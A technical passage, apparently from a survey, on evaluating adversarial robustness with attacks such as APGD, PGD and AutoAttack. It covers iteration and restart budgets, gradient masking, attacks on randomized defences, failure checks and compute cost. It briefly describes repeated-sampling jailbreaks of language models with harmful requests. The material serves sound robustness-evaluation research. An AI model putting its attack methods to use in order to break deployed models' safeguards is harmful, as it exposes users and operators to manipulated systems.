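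The fixed step size may partly explain why PGD barely improved on Delta2. McDonald and colleagues set it to 0.1, which is 1.6ε if it applies to pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A step that large moves a value across most of its allowed range, and PGD never reduces it. APGD might have kept improving by taking smaller steps, so these curves are better evidence about this version of PGD than about longer attacks in general.

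### Budgets that change which attack is stronger

The ranking of two attacks can change with the iteration budget. Yamamura and colleagues ran ACG and ReACG, their two attacks based on conjugate gradients, for N = 50, 100, 200, 400 and 1,000 iterations. On typical CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models, ReACG left fewer images correctly classified up to about N = 200, but ACG was stronger from N = 400 onwards. On ImageNet models, ReACG was stronger at every budget.

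The step schedule may be one reason for the reversal. ReACG has six checkpoints and can't reduce its step below ε/32, whereas ACG uses APGD's eight and can go down to ε/128. In a long run, ACG therefore has many more iterations for very fine adjustments. But the same schedules did not produce a reversal on ImageNet, so they can't be the whole explanation.

Yamamura and colleagues also gave both attacks several random starting points. ReACG stayed ahead on ImageNet and also on the CIFAR models, where lengthening the run had changed which attack did better. For an evaluator with a budget of 1,000 iterations per image, the choice between one run of 1,000 and ten runs of 100 therefore matters.

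Liu and colleagues introduced SDM, an attack that works through several losses in turn, and compared it with PGD and APGD at totals of 10 to 1,000 iterations. They tested the attacks on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255. APGD improved the most steeply and levelled off only after 500 iterations, so they conclude that it is a poor choice when computing power is scarce.

For APGD, however, the total includes all restarts:

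| Total iterations | Restarts | Iterations in each run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 20 | 5 | 4 |
| 50 | 5 | 10 |
| 100 | 5 | 20 |
| 200 | 10 | 20 |
| 500 | 10 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 |

With a total of 20 iterations, each APGD run had four. With N = 4, the checkpoint formula makes APGD review its step size after every iteration, so it may halve the step before exploring. A single run of 20 iterations would have been a fairer use of the budget. Liu's team searched for the best way to divide each total among SDM's stages but used a simple rule to divide APGD's, which adds to SDM's advantage at low totals.

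The added iterations are also used differently along the curve. Up to a total of 100, the runs get longer while the number of restarts stays at five. Between 100 and 200, only the number of restarts changes. Above 200, the runs get longer again. The curve levels off after 500 because, with ten restarts, going from 50 to 100 iterations per run broke few further images on this model, so it doesn't show that a single APGD run needs 500 iterations.

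With 500 iterations in total, SDM succeeded on 58.79% of images and APGD on 57.28%, so a stronger attack than APGD was possible. PGD, in one run of 500 iterations, succeeded on 56.55%.

### The restart curve

Unlike the effect of a longer run, the effect of restarts has an exact formula. Take one image, and let p be the probability that a run from a random starting point breaks it. If the starting points are independent, all R runs fail with probability (1 − p)^R, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^R. Since p differs from image to image, the expected success rate on a test set is

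S(R) = 1 − E[(1 − p)^R]

where E is the average over images.

Suppose p is 0.9 for 40% of the images, 0.05 for another 10%, and zero for the remaining 50%. The table shows the expected share of all images that the attack breaks.

| Restarts | Images with p = 0.9 | Images with p = 0.05 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.0% | 0.5% | 36.5% |
| 2 | 39.6% | 1.0% | 40.6% |
| 5 | 40.0% | 2.3% | 42.3% |
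| 20 | 40.0% | 6.4% | 46.4% |
| 100 | 40.0% | 9.9% | 49.9% |

The curve rises quickly over the first few runs because of the easy images, then slowly for dozens more because of the difficult ones. It can never exceed 50%.

This curve can't be predicted from the average p, which is 0.365 here. If every image had that p, five runs would break 89.7% of them, more than twice the true figure. Variation between images always makes restarts less effective than they would be if every image had the average p, because later runs mostly go to images on which the attack rarely or never works.

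The expected gain from one more run after R runs is E[p(1 − p)^R]. After five runs in the example, the next one adds about 0.4 percentage points, or four images in a test set of 1,000. Enough further runs would succeed on another 7.7% of the images, but an evaluator who sees such a small gain might conclude that the attack has nearly finished.

On Madry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, five APGD runs with cross-entropy lowered robust accuracy by only 0.19 percentage points more than one run did. By the same formula, if even 1% of the images had p = 0.5, those images alone would have produced an expected difference of 0.47 points. So for nearly every image, a run of APGD either almost always succeeds or almost always fails. Five runs are too few to tell how many of the surviving images have p = 0, because an image with p = 0.001 also survives five runs with a probability of 99.5%.

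The formula assumes that each run repeats the same random experiment. If every run starts at the original image and nothing else is random, p is either 0 or 1 and restarts don't help. AutoAttack's targeted runs have different target classes, so each has its own success probability p_t. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 minus the product of all the terms (1 − p_t).

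### Power laws and ceilings

Whether the restart curve keeps rising or reaches a ceiling depends on the images with the smallest p. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) worked this out for repeated attempts with language models in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. Earlier studies had found that −log S(R) falls as a power law in the number of attempts, a·R^(−b), when a model tries each mathematics problem many times or is given many versions of each harmful request. This was puzzling because the chance of failing every attempt on any single problem or request falls exponentially, which is much faster.

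The explanation lies in the spread of p. Suppose that close to zero the density of p has the form C · p^(b−1), with b > 0 and no requests at exactly zero. After many attempts, only requests with a very small p are left, and for these (1 − p)^R is close to e^(−Rp). The expected share left is therefore approximately

∫ C · p^(b−1) · e^(−Rp) dp = C · Γ(b) · R^(−b)

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is a constant for any given b. When the share left is small, it is nearly equal to −log S(R), so this is the power law. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions, so a power law in the average requires a density of this form near zero.

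If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, b equals 1, and the expected share left after R attempts is exactly 1/(R + 1). Nine attempts leave 10% and 99 leave 1%. When b is smaller, more requests have a very low chance of success. With b = 0.3, halving the share left takes about ten times as many attempts.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked the explanation against data that Hughes and colleagues collected in 2024 using 159 harmful requests. For the versions of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini in that study, the measured values of p had the required tail near zero, and the average followed a power law. But Hughes and colleagues broke Llama 3 8B on every request within their budget, so it had no tail of nearly impossible requests, and its curve fell faster than any power law.

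The mixture of 40%, 10% and 50% doesn't give a power law. Its share of unbroken images is

0.5 + 0.1 · 0.95^R + 0.4 · 0.1^R

which approaches one half exponentially. Any mixture with a finite number of values for p behaves in this way, with a ceiling set by the images that have p = 0. A combination of the two is possible as well: if some images have p = 0 and the others have a power-law tail, the success rate approaches its ceiling slowly, as a power law. In a finite test set, even this must eventually become exponential, once the attack has made many more attempts than 1/p for the hardest image it can break.

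Attack success against image classifiers is likely to have a ceiling. For some images, certification methods can prove that no adversarial example exists, so p is exactly zero. Other images have adversarial examples that a given attack cannot find from any starting point. A language model that samples its answers at random usually has some chance of giving a harmful one, however small, which makes a long tail more plausible. The exponents from attacks on language models therefore don't apply to APGD on classifiers.

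It takes many runs to tell whether the success rate has reached a ceiling or is still rising slowly, because n attempts reveal little about per-attempt success probabilities below 1/n. Schaeffer and colleagues partly overcame this by fitting a distribution to the success counts, including the number of requests with no successes. On artificial data with a known exponent, the relative error was about a tenth of that from fitting a straight line to the logarithms. The method still assumes a shape for the distribution below 1/n, and that assumption would fail if some share of images had a success probability of exactly zero.

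### Why a single run follows neither law

The iterations of one run are not independent attempts, because each starts where the previous one ended, follows the gradient there, and carries over some momentum. A run can spend 1,000 iterations around a local maximum where no adversarial example exists, and further iterations then have no chance of success. Another run can approach an exact target text for 3,000 iterations before succeeding.

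Run length and restarts can share one formula if p depends on the budget. Let p(N) be the probability that a run of N iterations breaks a particular image. The expected success rate is then

S(R, N) = 1 − E[(1 − p(N))^R]

This determines how success grows with R for any given N, but it does not restrict how p(N) changes with N. For APGD, p(N) can fall on some images when N increases, because the new iteration budget changes the path of the search.

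Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 iterations for one image, and a run succeeds half the time with 600 or more iterations but never with fewer. Twenty runs of 500 iterations would always fail, one run of 10,000 would succeed half the time, and at least one of ten runs of 1,000 would succeed 99.9% of the time. If each 500-iteration run instead had a 20% chance of success on a different image, at least one of twenty such runs would succeed 98.8% of the time.

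The LLaVA results at ε = 2/255 don't show whether the 61 trials that failed with 500 iterations needed a longer run or whether many of them needed only another starting point. Twenty restarts of 500 iterations on those 61 would use as many iterations per trial as the 10,000-iteration attack and would show how many of the failures came from the length of the run.

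## Failures that more iterations do not repair

When further iterations stop causing new misclassifications, the model may be robust on the remaining images, or the search may be stuck. The success curve is flat in either case. A flat end within a single APGD run is even weaker evidence of robustness, because the last steps can be so small that the curve would level off on almost any model.

A search can get stuck because the gradient is zero, because randomness in the model obscures the gradient, or because the gradient leads to a local maximum that isn't an adversarial example.

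### Gradients that round to zero

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the image is

∇CE = −(1 − p_y) · ∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i · ∇z_i

where p_i is the probability the model assigns to class i. If the model gives nearly all the probability to the correct class y, then 1 − p_y and every other p_i are close to zero, and so is the whole gradient. In exact arithmetic this wouldn't matter under l∞, because the attack uses only the sign of each entry. But computers round very small numbers to zero, and the sign of zero is zero.

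*Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. For one image, the two logits were 49.218 and −48.582. The wrong class should have had a probability of about 3 · 10⁻⁴³, but the calculation returned exactly 0 for it and 1 for the correct class, so the gradient was zero. For a similar image with logits of 18.516 and −18.059, the wrong class had a probability of 1.3 · 10⁻¹⁶ and the gradient was nonzero.

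The two parts of the gradient disappear at different sizes of the correct logit's lead. In single precision (32-bit), the correct class's probability p_y rounds to exactly 1 once the lead reaches about 17. The gradient then loses the term that lowers the correct logit but keeps the term that raises a rival's. This second term disappears when the rival's probability rounds to zero, at a lead of between 87 and 103, depending on how the hardware treats very small numbers. In half precision, p_y rounds to 1 at a lead of about 8.

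If the gradient is zero at the starting point, APGD never leaves it, and every iteration tests the same image, however long the run. The trial point equals the current point, and momentum adds nothing because there was no earlier move. Since the loss doesn't rise, APGD halves its step size at every checkpoint, but a smaller step makes no difference when the gradient is zero.

Dividing all the logits by the same positive constant solves the problem. The highest logit stays the highest, so an image that fools the rescaled model also fools the original. Dividing the first pair of ballot logits by 100 reduces the lead to 0.978 and gives probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, which are large enough for a usable gradient. If the constant is too large, however, the probabilities become nearly equal and the attack pushes towards every wrong class at once instead of the closest one.

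Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD hardly worked. Dividing the logits by a constant made the robustness estimate much more accurate. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured the same failure in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*. A 100-iteration PGD attack left 79.12% of images correctly classified with plain cross-entropy and 40.15% with rescaled logits, compared with 39.77% for AutoAttack.

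The rescaling in that test divides each image's logits by the gap between the two highest ones, making the new gap 1. Yu and colleagues also derived the gap t that maximises the leading factor in the gradient. With two classes, this means maximising t / (1 + eᵗ), which gives t ≈ 1.28. Their optimised version left 40.12% accuracy on the same model, so the exact gap hardly matters once the gradient is no longer zero.

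They also attribute cross-entropy's weaker results on ordinary robust models to rounding errors. On Carmon2019, for example, robust accuracy was 61.60% under plain cross-entropy and 59.70% under their loss. This gain doesn't isolate the effect of rounding, because rescaling also changes the weights p_i, and therefore the gradient's direction, even in exact arithmetic.

Changing the loss can also fix a failing attack. The largest failure in Croce and Hein's tests was on a CIFAR-10 defence by Pang and colleagues (2020). One run of APGD with cross-entropy left 89.48% of images correctly classified, while APGD with the targeted DLR loss left 0.00%. The targeted attack used nine runs, but five untargeted runs with DLR left only 0.49%, so the extra target classes can't explain the difference. Vanishing gradients are a likely cause of the cross-entropy failure, since the DLR loss doesn't depend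 on the scale of the logits.

The ballot classifiers had no defence, yet they looked extremely robust. Mahmood and colleagues trained one ResNet-20 on clear marks only and another on ambiguous marks too. They attacked each network on 500 filled and 500 blank bubbles, running APGD with cross-entropy and with the numerator of the DLR loss, which for two classes is the difference between the logits.

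| ε | Clear marks, cross-entropy | Clear marks, logit difference | Ambiguous marks, cross-entropy | Ambiguous marks, logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 100% | 100% | 16.8% | 0% |
| 16/255 | 100% | 99.5% | 64.7% | 0% |
| 64/255 | 100% | 50.0% | 64.5% | 0% |
| 255/255 | 100% | 0% | 64.4% | 0% |

The cross-entropy results can't be correct. At ε = 255/255, the attacker can replace the image with any other, including one from the opposite class, so true robust accuracy is zero. The second version also appears more robust at 16/255 than at 4/255, which can't be true either.

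### Models with random components

Some defences add noise to the image or make other random choices each time they classify it. The gradient then changes from one pass to the next, even at the same point. Expectation over transformation (EoT) averages it over m passes with independent random choices r_1, …, r_m:

g = (1/m) · Σ_j ∇L(x′, y; r_j)

Averaging the gradients from m passes estimates the gradient of the average loss, with a random error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. Suppose the average gradient for one pixel value is 1, with normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 5. A single pass gives the correct sign only 58% of the time. Averaging 20 passes raises this to 81%, and 100 passes to 98%. Each pass requires another gradient computation.

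Noise also makes APGD's step-size rules unreliable, because they compare losses between iterations. If the noise is much larger than the real changes in the loss, about half the steps appear to raise it. That is below the 75% threshold, so APGD will usually halve its step size whether or not the search is making progress. The best point so far may also have a high loss because of noise.

An adversarial example for a randomized model has to fool it on future random draws too. Croce and Hein therefore see an advantage in attacking these models with the cross-entropy loss, because the attack then keeps lowering the model's confidence in the correct class after the first misclassification.

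### The "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence

In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence that combines randomness with an unusual way of merging predictions. It makes several copies of an image at different resolutions, adds noise and other random changes, and passes them through the network together. Small classifiers attached to several layers each produce a set of logits, which CrossMax then merges. It subtracts each classifier's highest logit from all of that classifier's logits, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score from all of that class's scores, and returns the third-highest score for each class.

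The defence seemed promising partly because unrestricted attacks on it produced images with recognisable features of the target class, as attacks on robust models often do. It also did well against AutoAttack. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, retrained it with the released code and adapted APGD to it. They replaced CrossMax with a simple average, attacked this version with 100 EoT samples per step, and then tested the resulting images on the full defence. The corrected version of their paper, from February 2025, gives these accuracies on 100 test images at ε = 8/255, with the standard deviation over ten runs:

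| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 ± 2.8% | 64.1 ± 2.4% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 ± 2.3% | 47.9 ± 2.7% |
| APGD without CrossMax, with EoT | 16.4 ± 2.2% | 16.8 ± 1.3% |
| The same with a larger starting radius | 15.3 ± 2.7% | 16.0 ± 1.5% |
| The same with 1,000 steps in total | 13.8 ± 2.5% | 15.9 ± 1.7% |

Replacing CrossMax and averaging the gradients lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 45.4 points compared with AutoAttack. Starting with a larger radius lowered it by another 1.1 points, and increasing the steps from 100 to 1,000 lowered it by 1.5. On CIFAR-100, these last two changes lowered accuracy by only 0.8 and 0.1 points. With ten runs, the standard error of each CIFAR-10 mean is about 0.8 points, so the drops of 1.1 and 1.5 points could be due to chance.

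A parallel series of PGD attacks separates the effect of replacing CrossMax from that of EoT, which the APGD results don't. On CIFAR-10, 500 steps of PGD on the full defence left 54.0% accuracy. Attacking the version without CrossMax lowered this to 32.6%, and adding EoT lowered it to 27.5%. Then using more steps, more EoT samples and a margin loss lowered it to 11.3%, but the effect of each of these three changes alone is unknown.

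The first of these PGD results was already 7.8 points below AutoAttack's. Zhang and colleagues think the large number of steps helped PGD cope with the randomness, which is plausible because errors in individual steps partly cancel out over a long run. More iterations can therefore partly substitute for EoT, but they can't correct the misleading gradients that CrossMax produces. In a separate test of APGD on 32 images, using too few EoT samples weakened the attack considerably, while using more than 100 did not consistently strengthen it.

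An earlier version of the paper, by Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr, overstated the attack's success because of a bug. Each stage of the attack measured the limit ε from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so after k stages a pixel value could have moved by k · 8/255. Some changes were ten times larger than allowed. Fort discovered the error. The corrected version also includes APGD results from Schlarmann, Croce and Hein. Zhang and colleagues saved the final images from their amended PGD attack to disk and used a separate program to test them against the original images and the full defence.

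### Poor local maxima

Even an accurate, non-zero gradient can lead the search to a local maximum where the model still classifies the image correctly. The number of adversarial examples an attack has missed is usually unknown, but a certified lower bound on robust accuracy can give a maximum. On an MNIST network with a certified bound of 93.32%, one run of APGD with cross-entropy left 95.32% of images correctly classified, compared with 93.96% for the full AutoAttack.

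The APGD run therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 136 of the 10,000 test images (1.36%), and the certified bound shows that it missed no more than 200. Targeted APGD with the DLR loss left 94.88% of the images correctly classified, and five untargeted runs left 94.77%, so neither a different loss nor several restarts closed most of the gap. Square Attack, the random search in AutoAttack, left 93.97% by itself, one image more than all four attacks together.

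Poor local maxima are a plausible explanation, but flat regions of the loss could produce the same result. Croce and Hein tested longer APGD runs on other MNIST models, not this one, so a larger budget might have closed part of the gap here. However, gradient attacks had similar trouble on the other MNIST models. Square Attack did at least as well as both versions of APGD on all nine.

A discontinuous model is harder still to attack with APGD, because the gradient does not reflect the jumps in the model's output. Xiao and colleagues (2020) built such a model for CIFAR-10. APGD with cross-entropy left 39.99% of images correctly classified, Square Attack left 20.44%, and AutoAttack left 18.50%. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack 10,000 queries and ten restarts instead of 5,000 queries and one run, it left 8.0% of 500 images correctly classified. AutoAttack overestimated this model's robustness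 by about ten percentage points.

### Checks for a failed search

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned several common checks into automatic tests. One computes how much of the total improvement in the loss came in the last ten iterations, and raises an alarm if the share is 1% or more. This catches runs that stopped too early, but a stuck search passes it because its loss is no longer changing. Other tests look for the causes of a stuck search:

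- **Zero gradients.** The test computes the gradient at the original image and raises an alarm if every entry is zero or the calculation fails.
- **An unstable loss.** It draws 100 points within an l2 distance of 0.001 from the image and raises an alarm if the loss differs from its original value by at least 10% on average.
- **Failure without a limit.** It removes the limit ε and runs the attack again. Since the allowed region now contains images of every class, any failure must come from the attack.

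The last test would have exposed the false robustness of the ballot classifiers. Pintor and colleagues warn that passing all the tests doesn't prove a model is robust, because the tests cover only known failures. They also found a problem in AutoAttack's code that affects attacks through a substitute model, like the one on Ensemble Everything Everywhere. When AutoAttack fails on the substitute, it returns the original image and discards the altered one, even though the altered image might have fooled the real target.

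Plotting the loss can help explain why a search is stuck. Zhang and colleagues plotted it over a two-dimensional slice through an image, with one axis towards an adversarial example and the other in a random direction at right angles. The loss of the full Ensemble Everything Everywhere defence had large spikes. Fixing the random choices made the surface much smoother but left a significant local optimum, while averaging over many random draws removed the large spikes and left small ones. This suggested that the attack needed EoT. A smooth plot doesn't rule out problems elsewhere, because it covers only two of an image's thousands of dimensions.

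Zhang and colleagues also ran a unit test proposed by Zimmermann and colleagues in 2022. The evaluator replaces the model's last layer and trains the new one so that every test input has a nearby point with a different label. The attack should then succeed every time. The original evaluation of Ensemble Everything Everywhere passed in only 60% of cases, which showed that its attack was too weak without the need for a stronger attack to compare it with.

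Changing the loss and running a gradient-free attack are easier because AutoAttack already does both. Croce and Hein's results for individual attacks on CIFAR-10 models show why an evaluator needs more than one check. The first model, by Madry and colleagues, is an ordinary adversarially trained network included for comparison.

| Model | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
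|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues | 44.75% | 44.28% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Pang and colleagues | 89.48% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 79.67% | 41.16% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Kim and Wang | 56.64% | 35.93% | 61.30% | 34.22% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 39.99% | 32.34% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

A gradient attack uses more information about the model than Square Attack, so it should normally do better. It did much worse on the models by Pang et al., Atzmon et al. and Xiao et al., a clear sign that it was failing. On Kim and Wang's model, APGD with cross-entropy beat Square Attack, as expected, but still overestimated robustness by more than 22 points, which only changing the loss revealed.

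*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses three such checks to argue that its method does not mask gradients: robust accuracy falls with more iterations, falls with stronger attacks, and is lower under white-box than black-box attacks. These are reasonable minimum requirements, but Kim and Wang's model meets the third even though its result with cross-entropy is misleading.

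### Where AutoAttack still overstates robustness

The clearest case from 2025 and 2026 is the Ensemble Everything Everywhere defense. Zhang and colleagues lowered its accuracy to 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and 13.6% on CIFAR-100, counting an image as broken if either the PGD or the APGD attack succeeded. AutoAttack had overestimated the defense's accuracy by at least 51 points on CIFAR-10 and 34 on CIFAR-100. For the MeanSparse model on RobustBench, AutoAttack's known error is only about two points.

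Software errors can also produce wrong gradients. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, cites work by Kassis and colleagues on defences that clean an image with a diffusion model before classifying it. They found that common implementations computed incorrect gradients through the cleaning step, and they released corrected code. Neither more iterations nor a different loss would fix this error.

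Cleaning an image doesn't always produce false robustness, though. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct the image before classification. One, Hyperprior, showed typical gradient masking and failed against adapted attacks. Models with more realistic reconstructions lost little accuracy under the same attacks. At ε = 16/255, gradients from a substitute network sometimes worked better than the defence's own, another sign that the true gradient was a poor guide for the attack.

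Older results suggest that adapting the attack helps against some defences but makes little difference against leading adversarially trained models. In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) built a program that searches for a suitable combination of attack, loss and changes to the model. It broke 3.0 to 50.8 percentage points more images than AutoAttack on 10 of 24 defences. On five leading adversarially trained models from RobustBench, its results differed from AutoAttack's by at most 0.08 points.

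More computing time did help against one defence, an adversarially trained version of Xiao and colleagues' discontinuous model at ε = 4/255. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 64.91%. The program's attack reduced it to 63.56% under the usual time limit, and to 17.70% when each attack could take up to 30 seconds per image. The longer limit also allowed slower kinds of attack, so this isn't evidence that a longer APGD run would have worked.

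Yu and colleagues' 2025 tests also suggest that AutoAttack is hard to beat on ordinary robust models. Their optimised loss came close to AutoAttack on most of 30 models with a single run of 100 iterations, but didn't beat it on any. AutoAttack used at least 4,900 iterations, so a longer search with the new loss might find more adversarial examples.

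## What an evaluation costs, and how budgets are chosen

Nearly all the computing time of a gradient attack goes into gradients. Each one takes a forward and a backward pass through the model. The cost of an evaluation is therefore roughly

gradient evaluations = images still unbroken × N × R × m

Here N is the iteration budget, R is the number of runs per image (restarts or target classes), and m is the number of EoT samples per iteration, which is 1 for a model without random components. The number of unbroken images falls as runs succeed, so the exact count is

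G = N · m · (U₁ + U₂ + … + U_R)

where U_r is the number of images that the model still classifies correctly when run r begins.

Hou, Gao and Liu (2025) estimate in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* that 100 PGD steps take about 200 times as much computation as classifying the image once. This assumes that a backward pass takes as much computation as a forward pass, which is a fair approximation for an attack because it needs the gradient for the image but can skip the gradients for the model's weights.

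### Three worked examples

An image that survives AutoAttack's ten APGD runs, one on cross-entropy and nine targeted, requires 100 + 9 × 100 = 1,000 gradient evaluations. On Madry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, the first run attacks 8,714 of the 10,000 test images, uses 871,400 evaluations and leaves 4,475 images unbroken. The full AutoAttack leaves 4,404 unbroken, so at least that many survive the targeted runs, which therefore use between 3.96 and 4.03 million evaluations. The total is about 4.9 million evaluations, nine-tenths of them on images that the attack never breaks.

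Croce and Hein point out that APGD is the fastest component of AutoAttack. On an image that withstands every attack, the APGD parts take 2,000 passes through the model, FAB takes at least 1,800, and Square Attack, which uses only forward passes, takes 5,000. Halving APGD's iterations would reduce the total by at most about 11%.

Averaging over random draws multiplies the number of evaluations. For randomised models, Croce and Hein used one untargeted run of 100 iterations with each of two losses and 20 samples per iteration, or 2 × 100 × 20 = 4,000 evaluations per surviving image. One of these defences took so much compute to run that they attacked only 1,000 test images. A run of 1,000 steps with 100 samples per step, the scale of the longest APGD attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere, takes 100,000 evaluations per image. For 100 images that is up to 10 million evaluations, twice as many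 as AutoAttack's APGD parts need for the whole CIFAR-10 test set on Madry's model.

The third example is the 10,000-iteration attack on LLaVA. Its 150 trials take up to 150 × 10,000 = 1.5 million evaluations for one model at one radius. The eight tests on robust encoders (four encoders at two radii) took about 12 million evaluations, because nearly every attack used its full budget. Each evaluation runs through a model with seven billion parameters.

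### From evaluations to hours

*VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the few published running times for APGD on a vision-language model. The researchers estimate that attacking LLaVA-1.5 7B on captioning for the full COCO collection would take 25.5 hours on a single NVIDIA A6000 graphics card. They attacked only 500 images in their tests and scaled the time up in proportion to the number of images.

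They don't give the size of the full collection with this estimate, but the usual COCO test split has 5,000 images, and the usual split of Flickr30k, a second caption collection, has 1,000. Those sizes fit the Flickr30k estimate of 5.2 hours, about a fifth of the COCO figure. If the sizes are right, APGD took about 18 seconds per image, or 0.18 seconds per iteration. At that speed, 1.5 million evaluations would take a little over three days, and the eight tests on robust encoders about three and a half weeks. These figures are rough because the time per iteration also depends on text length and numerical precision.

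Running time doesn't always fall in proportion to the number of iterations. VEAttack, Mei and colleagues' own method, took 8.5 hours on COCO with 100 iterations and 5.3 hours with 50. Halving the iterations saved only 38% of the time, probably because the model still had to caption every image. Captioning the unaltered images took 1.33 hours.

### Budgets in current use

AutoAttack's 100 iterations per run have become the usual reference point. Doldo and colleagues cite older guidance, from 2018 and 2019 by Athalye, Carlini and others, that recommends at least 1,000. They compare one such evaluation on ImageNet to 100 epochs of training, or 100 passes through the training images. The figure is closer to 39 epochs for the 50,000 images in their own tests, since ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images. That is still far more computation than many research groups can devote to a single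 test.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) ran its experiments on one consumer graphics card and gives limited computing power as the reason for its reduced test. The test ran 40 iterations on a quarter of the CIFAR test images, which took a tenth of the computation of a full gradient attack. The paper argues that vulnerable images usually break early and that extra steps on the others add little. This agrees with Doldo and colleagues' tests, where half of the broken images needed at most three iterations on every model. The argument doesn't hold for the exact-text attacks on LLaVA, many of which needed far longer runs.

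For multimodal models, 100 iterations remained a standard choice in 2026. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) ran APGD for 100 iterations at half precision on 500 images from each of six datasets. That is up to 300,000 evaluations per model and radius, or about 15 hours at the speed estimated above. Its targeted attacks used 10,000 iterations, but on only 25 images with three target captions, for a total of 75 trials, half as many as Schlarmann and colleagues ran.

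The table compares these budgets for an image, or a trial, on which the attack never succeeds.

| Evaluation | Gradient evaluations |
|---|---|
| One APGD run in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* | 40 |
| APGD with one reference caption, Malik and colleagues | 100 |
| Both APGD parts of AutoAttack | 1,000 |
| Advice from 2018 and 2019 | 1,000 or more |
| AutoAttack's APGD parts for randomised models | 4,000 |
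| Targeted attack on a vision-language model | 10,000 |
| PGD by Qin and colleagues, 180 restarts of 200 iterations | 36,000 |
| 1,000 steps with 100 EoT samples | 100,000 |

More gradient evaluations don't guarantee a stronger attack. Qin and colleagues used 36 times as many per surviving image as AutoAttack's APGD parts do, and got almost the same robust accuracy.

The choice of what to attack can matter more than the length of the runs. Malik and colleagues also ran a version of the stronger sequence of attacks by Schlarmann and colleagues, which applies its later runs only to images that still score above a threshold. On COCO at ε = 8/255, a LLaVA model with a robust encoder scored 48.55 after the single APGD run and 17.91 after the sequence. The sequence changes the captions, the precision and the number of runs together, so the lower score can't be attributed to any one of them.

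### Stopping at the first success

An evaluator who only needs to know whether an attack can succeed on an image can stop the attack at the first adversarial example. Doldo and colleagues report that the standard PGD implementations in three common libraries, Foolbox, CleverHans and ART, always run every iteration without checking for success along the way.

In their results for ConvNeXt-L, a robust ImageNet model, stopping early saved 25% of the iterations. The model classified 38,740 of the 50,000 unaltered images correctly, so running 1,000 iterations on each would have taken 38.7 million. PGD broke 9,665 of them, after 3.6 iterations on average, and stopping there reduced the total to 29.1 million. The saving almost equals the share of attacked images that PGD broke, so it is smallest on robust models, which take the most computation to evaluate. In the AutoAttack example above, stopping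 early within the first APGD run could save at most 0.42 million of the 4.9 million evaluations.

Stopping the attack on an image as soon as it fools the model doesn't change robust accuracy if the model is deterministic. But the attack ends before it can increase the loss further, so the final image may fool the model only narrowly. That makes it less likely to fool a randomised model on its next random draw or to transfer to a related model. Graphics cards also process images in batches, so stopping early on one image saves time only if the program removes that image from the batch or replaces it with another.

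### Detecting a cycle in fixed-step PGD

Early stopping saves nothing on images that never break. For these, Doldo and colleagues use the fact that each step of fixed-step PGD depends only on the current point:

x(k+1) = F(x(k))

Each iteration applies the same function F, which combines the gradient, the sign, the fixed step size and the projection, so the next point depends only on the current one. If the run returns to an earlier point, so that x(k) = x(j) for some j < k, it will repeat the points that followed x(j) indefinitely. The program has already checked all of these points and found no adversarial example, so further iterations can't find one either.

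The search can return exactly to an earlier point, even in a space with thousands of dimensions, because the sign step moves each value by a fixed amount and projection holds many values exactly at the edge of their range. This often leaves the search few points it can move to. In the simplest loop, it alternates between two points on the boundary. Doldo and colleagues also saw loops of four or more points, mostly on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

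Their program stores a short numerical fingerprint of each visited point instead of the whole image. Two different points could in principle share a fingerprint, which would wrongly end a run, but robust accuracy was the same with and without cycle detection on all 12 models. The table shows five of these models, with a limit of 1,000 iterations and a step of ε/4. Both totals already include early stopping.

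| Model | Dataset | Without cycle detection | With cycle detection | Saving | Median for surviving images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 29.1 million | 2.7 million | 91% | 82 |
| ViT-B-ConvStem | ImageNet | 27.6 million | 16.1 million | 42% | 578 |
| R18_ddpm | CIFAR-10 | 6.0 million | 0.2 million | 96% | 33 |
| Carmon2019 | CIFAR-10 | 6.2 million | 3.4 million | 46% | 442 |
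| Improving_edm | CIFAR-100 | 4.5 million | 4.4 million | 2% | 1,000 |

On ConvNeXt-L, robust accuracy was 58.15% with or without checking for cycles. On half of the surviving images, PGD had returned to an earlier point by iteration 82, so more than 900 of the 1,000 recommended iterations would have repeated known points. On Improving_edm, most surviving images showed no cycle within 1,000 iterations, and checking made the evaluation about 2% slower. Checking also saves less in short runs. With a limit of 100 iterations, the reduction was 20% to 60% in several cases.

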